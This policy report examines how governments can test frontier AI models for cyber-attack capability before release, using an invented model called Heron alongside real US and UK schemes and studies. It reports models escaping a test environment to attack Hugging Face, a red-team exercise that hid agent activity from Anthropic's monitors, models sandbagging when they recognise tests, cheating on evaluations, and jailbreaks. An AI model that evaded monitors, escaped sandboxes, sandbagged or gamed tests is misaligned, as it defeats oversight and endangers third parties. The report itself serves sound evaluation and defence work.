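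Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so officials can get months of notice. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose Heron's developer used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations but trained the model heavily on records of real break-ins. Heron would fall below the American threshold, while a less capable model trained with ten times as many operations would exceed it. The threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to achieve the same ability with less compute.

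Measured capability is closer to what officials care about, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A capability trigger also catches only the dangers that the test measures. If the trigger were a cyber score, it would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus.

Selecting models by developer size spares small companies the cost of testing. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses both compute and revenue thresholds and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold would miss Heron if a start-up with 40 employees built it, even though the hospitals would be in just as much danger.

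Choosing models by intended use works well for products that do one job. The EU's AI Act, for example, has stricter rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. But Heron's developer might sell it as a programming assistant, and someone could use its skill at finding bugs to break into a hospital's records. The developer also writes the product description, so it can word it to avoid the rule.

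A government could combine these triggers by using a low compute threshold, say 10²⁵ operations, to select models for a screening test lasting a day or two, and reserving the full test for models that do well on it. Because the screening test is short, the threshold can be low enough to include Heron. The testers should also be able to ask for a model below the threshold if they have a specific reason, such as worrying results from the developer's own tests.

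### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The United States chose measured capability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design a testing scheme. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The scheme works like this:

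1. The agencies build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets that definition, even while the model is still under development.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
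4. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

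The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If Heron goes to trusted partners on 18 May and to the public on 1 June, the government's 30 days begin on 18 April. Summaries often miss this distinction. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes previews for the government before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the partner stage. If a developer releases straight to the public, there is no partner date from which to count the 30 days.

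The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause covers only section 3, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models later that month. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt forced to wait could not sue under the clause.

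An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Twelve days later, Trump privately signed a version with the 30-day window. The competitiveness concerns probably explain the cut, though the summary doesn't directly connect the two.

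The White House met its August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document is unclassified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of frontier models the scheme covers.

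Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the scheme. Major developers might decline to join. The criteria for covered models might be too narrow, which is already a problem for anyone worried about biological weapons, since the order tests only for cyber capabilities. And the review might be too short to find the risks. The report also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmarks. Congress could close the first gap by legally requiring developers to join and the second by adding tests. The third is harder to close because a longer review also has drawbacks.

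### What a month of testing costs

The evaluator METR measures progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.6 days. The growth during a test is therefore:

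*growth = 2^(days of testing ÷ 109.6) − 1*

METR (2026) reports a longer doubling time of about seven months in its original dataset, which covers 2019 to 2025. The table compares the two rates.

| Length of test | Growth at the November 2026 rate | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| 30 days | 21% | 10% |
| 60 days | 46% | 22% |
| 90 days | 77% | 34% |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. At the current rate of growth, the longest horizon would reach about 33 hours by the end of a 30-day test and 48 hours by the end of a 90-day one.

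The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the growth during a 30-day test between 19% and 23%. The horizons are much less certain. One kind of systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in an earlier version of its task set.

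It is also unclear what a 21% longer horizon means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past that range, so the irregularity matters more for interpreting past progress than for planning a test now. A bigger problem for testers is that progress may not have sped up for every danger. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Hacking is often easy to check too, because a break-in either works or doesn't. A computer can't easily check help with making a biological weapon, so progress there may be slower.

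These figures describe the frontier as a whole, not the individual model being tested. Heron is no more dangerous on day 90 of a test than on day 1. But its developer loses more ground to rivals the longer it waits, and a rival may release a model with the same hacking ability before Heron's test ends. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 about twelve weeks later, on 1 September. A 90-day wait for each model would have filled the entire time between the two launches.

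### A calendar that starts during training

Testers can work for longer without adding to the delay if they start before the model is finished. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Executive Order 14409 already lets developers ask about models under development, so an American scheme could use checkpoints without a new order. For a public release on 1 June, Heron's calendar might look like this:

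| Date | What the testers receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | A checkpoint from midway through training | Run automated cyber tests and fix any problems with access |
| 15 March | A checkpoint from the end of the main training run | Repeat the tests, try the model on a replica hospital network, and ask the NSA for a provisional decision |
| 18 April | A nearly finished version with its tools | Begin the full 30-day test |
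| 18 May | The version going to trusted partners | Give the findings to the partners, who start fixing their systems |
| 25 May | The exact version that the public will get | Confirm what has changed and repeat the tests that gave the worst results |
| 1 June | The released product | Start watching for updates |

The testers spend 106 days with Heron before the trusted partners get it, but the developer has to hold back a nearly finished model for only 30 of those days. If Heron breaks into the replica hospital in mid-March, the real hospitals have eleven weeks to prepare, whereas Ball and Frazier's scheme would have given them only days.

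If an unfinished checkpoint of a model can already break into a hospital's computer network, the finished model probably can too, and officials should act on the warning. But officials shouldn't be reassured if the checkpoint fails, because developers often add important skills late, when they train a model to use tools and carry out long tasks. After a poor score, they can plan a shorter test for later, but they shouldn't cancel it.

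Sharing checkpoints would reveal more of the developer's secrets to testers, and some of the testers' work would be wasted when a company abandons a model or changes its plans. A developer might reasonably refuse to share the February checkpoint but agree to share the March one, which would still more than double the time for testing, from 30 days to 64.

### Updates after release

By July, Heron's developer may have changed the model several times. Fully retesting it after every change would be impractical. A reporting rule like the one for voting machines should cover new tools, further training that raises scores on dangerous tasks, weaker safeguards, and large increases in the computing time the model can use per task. A change to the chatbot's tone could go ahead without a test.

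The developer should compare each update with the last version that the testers fully examined, rather than with the previous update. Suppose the rule required a new test after a 10% improvement in hacking. Ten updates of 3% each would add up to a 34% improvement, yet none would trigger a test if the developer compared each one only with the one before.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from when trusted partners get the model, so a model that the company keeps to itself has no date to count from. That model may already be writing the company's code and running on its computers with access to other systems. Models in test environments carried out some of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

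Internal models also help to build their successors. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A government that waits for a model's release may therefore not see it until it has helped to train the next one.

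Companies already do some of this checking themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. A government could ask companies to notify it when they begin using a more capable model widely among their staff, and to share the review. It could then ask for a test if the review raised concerns. Requiring a full government test before any employee could use a model would slow research a lot, including safety research, so notification is probably the better starting point.

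### Open-weight models from abroad

An American or British tester usually has no agreement with a Chinese developer, and may first see its open-weight model when it is released. Pre-deployment testing is then impossible, but the testers can download the model on the first day, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. A test after release has to be quick to be useful, because criminals can download the model the same day. The testers should have the computers, the replica networks and the list of people to warn ready beforehand.

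Tests of closed models can also give warning of what open models will soon be able to do. If testers learn that Heron can break into a common hospital records system, they should assume that a model anyone can download will eventually be able to do the same. The hospitals then need to fix the flaw even if Heron's developer removes the ability or cancels the release.

The US government can ask for American open-weight models early. The August framework reportedly exempts them, but testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards. If a government has time to test only one of two equally capable models before release, it should choose the open one.

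### The dispute between the United States and Britain

Britain's testers depend on American companies, and in September 2026 the White House tried to put its own testers ahead of them.

At the start of that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, the first time it had bypassed UK AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American organisations had vetted the model. OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI, which tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of growing "protectionism" among American developers.

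On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official's stated reason was "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it.

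Politico's report came two days after the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment, but Politico reported that it appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic had written in its Mythos 5.1 announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Pressure from Washington is therefore a plausible explanation for the missing British test, perhaps a better one than embarrassment over UK AISI's earlier findings. But nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request.

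On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give Britain early access. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the report, but the White House and the companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

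### Going first, testing together or accepting each other's results

The developer's home government has a reasonable case for going first. If Heron can break into American hospitals, the United States will want to fix the hospitals' security before more people get access to the model, and each extra copy is another that someone could steal. But if each government needs 30 days, testing in turn takes 60, during which the frontier advances by 46%. Few companies would wait that long voluntarily, so the second government may not get to test the model before release.

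Governments that test a model jointly don't have to wait their turn. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two teams with different methods can catch each other's mistakes, and UK AISI has far more staff than CAISI. But the governments have to trust each other with secrets and decide in advance what to tell the company if they disagree.

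Under mutual recognition, one government tests the model and the other accepts the result. Many countries already do this for security products such as firewalls, under an agreement called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Mutual recognition saves the most work, but it depends on a shared standard. The American threshold is classified, so Britain might have to accept a result without knowing what standard the model had met.

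| Arrangement | Time if a full test takes 30 days | Growth of the frontier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government goes first | 60 days | 46% | The second government may never get its turn |
| Joint testing | 30 days | 21% | Both governments must protect the model and share secrets |
| Mutual recognition | 30 days | 21% | Nobody checks the first government's work |

Joint testing with a short head start for the home government is probably the best choice for a major new model. In Heron's calendar, American testers would start the full test on 18 April and British testers would join on 25 April. Both would finish on 18 May, so the company would lose no extra time. The British team would have 23 days instead of 30, and the Americans would have a week to deal with anything urgent in their own systems. Under the same rule, UK AISI would go first for a British company's model. Mutual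 recognition could cover small updates to a model that both governments had already tested.

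## Getting access to unreleased models and protecting their secrets

Heron's testers may have the model for a month, but how much they learn depends on the access the developer gives them. A customer account lets them ask questions and read the answers. Access closer to an employee's would also let them retrain the model and read the company's own test results. Deeper access makes a reassuring result easier to believe, but it gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak.

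*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate things a company can grant. It calls model access "black-box" if testers can only send inputs and read outputs, "grey-box" if they can also see or adjust some of the model's internals, and "white-box" if they can see and change all of them.

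### From ordinary queries to the weights

Testers can use ordinary queries to find out what the product will do for a customer who asks. If Heron breaks into the replica hospital, they know it has the skill, but if it refuses, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or its developer trained it to decline. Little can leak at this level of access beyond the model's existence and general abilities.

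A reduced-safeguard version lets testers ask for the attack directly. They can then test how well the normal version's refusals and filters hold up. If they have only the normal version, a negative result may only mean that the safeguards worked during the test, and somebody may find a way past them a week after release. But the reduced-safeguard version is itself a hacking tool. A criminal would pay more for a password to it than for one to the finished product, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious tester could use it in a cyber-attack.

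Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If Heron fails to get into the hospital network, the reasoning text may show that it misread an error message, or that it recognised the test and held back. Testers who see only the failure might mistake either for a lack of ability. A model can act on reasons it doesn't write down, so the text isn't a perfect guide. Companies guard it closely, since a competitor could use it to train a model that imitates theirs.

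Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. Testers could fine-tune Heron on a few hundred worked examples of break-ins and measure how much it improves, to better estimate the most it can do. Testers who skip this step learn little from a negative result on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same training. If the testers' examples leaked, criminals could follow them.

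Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. If Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its answer with a dangerous command, testers would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. Log-probabilities can reveal that chance on the first attempt. They can also help outsiders work out a model's size and design, so a company may treat them as trade secrets.

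Testers can learn what the company already knows by reading its internal documents and questioning its staff. At a minimum, the company answers a yes-or-no question, as OpenAI did when it confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. Full test records would show whether the company used weak tests or ran them only with the safeguards on. Without those records, testers might report that Heron seems harmless when an earlier checkpoint has already broken into a network. But a competitor could learn from the same records how the company trains its models, and an attacker could learn where its filters are weakest.

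The deepest access is to the model's weights, its trained parameters. Testers who can examine and alter its internal workings can look for signs that it is hiding an ability, or for a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues note that some backdoors are very hard to find from outside, even with full documentation. When they wrote, no external evaluator had piloted full white-box access to a closed model.

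Testers don't need their own copy of the weights for most of this work, because the developer can offer the tools through an interface and keep the weights on its servers. A government may still want a copy so that the developer can't see its classified questions. But if that copy were stolen, the theft couldn't be undone, and the thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards.

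Some invented figures show how much access can change the value of a negative result. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Heron can break into the hospital system, and that their test never reports a break-in that didn't happen. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

*(0.20 × share of real dangers missed) ÷ (0.20 × share of real dangers missed + 0.80)*

If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and ordinary queries miss 60% of real dangers, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 13%. If fine-tuning and access to a version with reduced safeguards cut the misses to 10%, the chance falls to about 2.4%.

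### How much access to ask for

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. These levels are separate from the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, a reduced-safeguard version, reasoning text | Instructions and tools the model gets, topics in its training data, how its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
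| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, custom training methods, direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

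Even the lowest level of access gives evaluators much more than a customer account would. The 20 business days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. In practice, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Twenty business days would just fit into the 30-day American window.

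One kind of access can't fully replace another. A thousand pages of documents are little use to a team with a week to read them, and fine-tuning takes time to set up. If a company can't give testers enough time, access to log-probabilities can partly compensate, because testers can get precise results from fewer attempts.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 access now, using an interface and confidentiality agreements to limit the risk. That seems a reasonable standard for a government to request for a major new model. However, they based the levels on public information, so some testers may already have had more access.

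### What the American agreements contain

The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 covered access to models and joint research on reducing risks. The US institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest public account of the terms:

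- CAISI can test models before release and assess them again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.
- Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.
- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

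The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because a week of queries and a month of fine-tuning would each count as one. NIST did not list the models or say how many tests came before release. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement includes the text of an agreement, and the White House's August framework is also unpublished, so the public doesn't know how long testers get, whether a company can refuse a request, what other agencies may do with a model, or who pays if the model leaks.

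Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times given government testers a lot, including details of known weaknesses in their safeguards. But the companies did so voluntarily, and a less cooperative developer could presumably sign the same kind of agreement and provide much less.

### Embedded assessments

A model that a company uses internally can do harm before there is a release to test. The amount of harm depends on which systems the model can reach and who is monitoring it, and testers can't learn either of these things from a copy of the model.

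In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity, but the monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on the cyber tests involved in the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator inside the company could have asked which tests the monitors covered.

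Early trials suggest that the approach works. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity look like something the monitors didn't cover. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The employee also found that the monitors missed helper agents started by other agents, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

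After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle first.

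| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; whether models pursue the aims their developers intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather evidence? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
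| When do they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Constant presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
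| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The team has six people, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

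OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. In November the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge.

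Apollo's part of the pilot shows how narrow access can weaken a negative result. Six of its staff are to spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Apollo finds nothing, readers will need to know what it couldn't examine. Its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Government testers should insist on the same right.

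Embedding six government employees at each of the five companies with CAISI agreements would take CAISI's whole staff. It would make more sense to have private evaluators maintain a constant presence and give them a way to report serious, unresolved dangers to the government. Charnock and colleagues support such a reporting route, but concede that it may make companies less willing to take part while assessments are voluntary.

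### What the government owes in return

A company that hands over an unreleased model needs to know who will see it. Security clearance helps keep out foreign spies, but it won't stop a tester from taking a job with a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before evaluators join a developer's competitors. They point out that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

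Testers' computers also need protection. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the credentials that let programs use a model. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft of a key to a version of Heron with reduced safeguards would have been far more serious.

Secure computing also protects outsiders from the model. In one cyber test by the security firm Irregular, a configuration mistake connected the test environment to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, according to OpenAI. A government tester should run cyber tests on machines with no physical route to the internet, rather than rely on telling the model it has no internet access.

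For classified tests that need a copy of the weights, the developer could install it on an isolated government system, and officials could delete it afterwards under the developer's supervision.

American federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and freedom of information laws in the United States and Britain have exemptions for commercial secrets. But courts can still demand documents, as when one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, a case Charnock and colleagues describe. A testing agreement can't override a court order, but it can require officials to warn the company and ask the court to keep the material confidential.

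The trusted partners who receive a model early could leak it too. Executive Order 14409 has no public criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on the functions partners perform. Those criteria should also include how well a partner can protect the model.

### When testers learn how to attack

To warn hospitals about Heron, testers have to find out how it breaks in. An intelligence agency could use the same knowledge to break into a foreign hospital, or keep the flaw secret to use later.

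Secret flaws can leak. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. It spread using a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly built the tool, and someone had stolen and published it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. They might have had more time to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

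Early testing adds less to a spy agency's powers than this history might suggest. The agency already employs skilled hackers, and it can use Heron like anyone else after 1 June. Testing gives it a few weeks' head start, a version that never refuses, and detailed knowledge of how to defeat the normal version's safeguards. Companies may worry most about the version that never refuses, because officials could use it to get around contract limits like those behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

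Excluding intelligence staff would lose the classified knowledge that makes government testing worthwhile, and testers can't forget what they have learned. The limits must therefore apply to what agencies do with the model and the flaws it finds. A civilian body should control access to the model, log every use, and supervise the intelligence staff who work on the tests. CAISI's agreements may already contain such limits, but the public has good reason to want to see them because evaluators from across government can take part.

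Britain and the United States both have formal procedures for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. The rule should be stricter for flaws found in testing, because the company lent its model for safety work. Officials should report each of these flaws to whoever can fix it, and any delay should need a minister's signature.

### A model access clause

A designer could adapt the following wording. The time limits are suggestions.

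1. **Access.** The developer will give the testing body the version it plans to release, with its tools, and a reduced-safeguard version. Testers may read the model's reasoning text, fine-tune it through the developer's systems, see the developer's own test results and question the staff who produced them.
2. **Time.** Testers will have at least 20 business days from the day the access works. The developer will report any change to the model during that time.
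3. **Refusals.** If the developer refuses a request for access, it will give its reasons in writing. The testers will state in their report what they could not examine.
4. **Weights.** The weights will stay on the developer's computers unless both sides agree to a classified test. In that case, officials will keep the copy on an isolated system and delete it within five days of finishing.
5. **Purpose.** The government will use this access only to test the model and help people defend themselves against it. No agency may use it to gather intelligence, carry out attacks, investigate anyone or train another model.
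6. **Flaws.** Testers will report any software flaw they find to those who can fix it within seven days. Only a named minister may delay a report, in writing, for up to 30 days, with a copy to the responsible committee of the legislature.
7. **People.** Only named, security-cleared staff may use the model, and the testing body will log what they do. They may not hold shares in AI companies, and must wait six months after the test before joining the developer or one of its competitors.
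8. **Secrets.** Officials will not share the developer's trade secrets outside the testing team without its consent. If a court demands them, officials will tell the developer, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep them confidential.
9. **Leaks.** If officials suspect a leak, they will cut off access at once, tell the developer within 24 hours and explain what happened within 14 days. The developer may suspend testing until they fix the cause. The government will pay for losses that its own breach of these terms causes.
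10. **Openness.** Either side may disclose that the test took place, what access the testers had, and any official request to delay or change the release.
11. **Release.** This agreement does not give the government power to approve or refuse a release. The developer may release the model on its planned date even if the testers have not finished.

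## Running the tests and judging what they show

With an access agreement signed, Heron's testers have a month to turn a general worry about hacking into a finding that officials can act on. Testing bodies have only begun to agree on how to do this. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

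### One evaluation from start to finish

Heron's results here are invented. The testers first describe the harm in a way that a test could confirm. "Heron could let a criminal with one stolen staff password lock a hospital out of its patient records" works because it specifies the attacker, the starting point and the damage, while "Heron is a cyber risk" is too vague. The testers then need different tests for whether Heron can carry out the attack alone and whether it makes an unskilled person more likely to succeed.

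Next, the testers design tasks that represent the harm. UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, graded by difficulty, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Heron's testers write 40 short challenges based on common hospital software and build a replica network with 25 steps between the stolen password and the patient records. A person solves every task first to prove that it can be done.

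The testers then need a baseline. They can time a skilled human on the same tasks, or run an older model whose real-world effects they already know. Suppose an expert takes 15 hours to cross the replica network and last year's best model gets stuck at step 9. If Heron also gets stuck at step 9, it probably adds little to the danger that hospitals already face.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing time and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. The testers take the reduced-safeguard version, give it standard hacking tools, try several sets of instructions, and raise the computing budget until the scores stop improving. In summer 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. Heron fails all ten attempts on the replica hospital with 10 million tokens (the word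 fragments that models read and write), but reaches the patient records in three of ten with 100 million.

A computer can check whether Heron retrieved the data, but a person has to check how it did so. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Heron might, for example, find an answer file that a tester accidentally left on the machine. The testers read the transcripts, which record each step, and throw out any success that came from cheating. They also repeat attempts that failed because a tool crashed. They set these scoring rules before the first run so that nobody can change them later to get a preferred result.

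Testers check the safeguards separately, on the version that customers will get. A few refusals don't prove much. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Reporting how much effort an attacker needs is more useful. Two specialists took six days to get past Heron's safeguards.

Finally, the testers write their judgement:

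> With reduced safeguards and 100 million tokens, Heron reached the patient records in 3 of 10 attempts. The replica hospital had no staff watching for intruders. Two specialists took six days to defeat the safeguards on the release version. We think Heron would probably let a moderately skilled criminal attack a poorly defended hospital. We have not tested whether it helps beginners.

An official can see from this which parts the testers observed, which part they inferred, and what they left out.

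### What recent state tests found

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, is a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real flaw in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the model must turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run whatever code the attacker chooses on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the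 41 tasks.

The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models tested earlier had managed six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

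UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on the test range. One success is enough to support the conclusion because it sets a lower bound on capability, to use the term from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). But ten attempts are too few to estimate how often the model would succeed, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The range was also easier to attack than a real company's network, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

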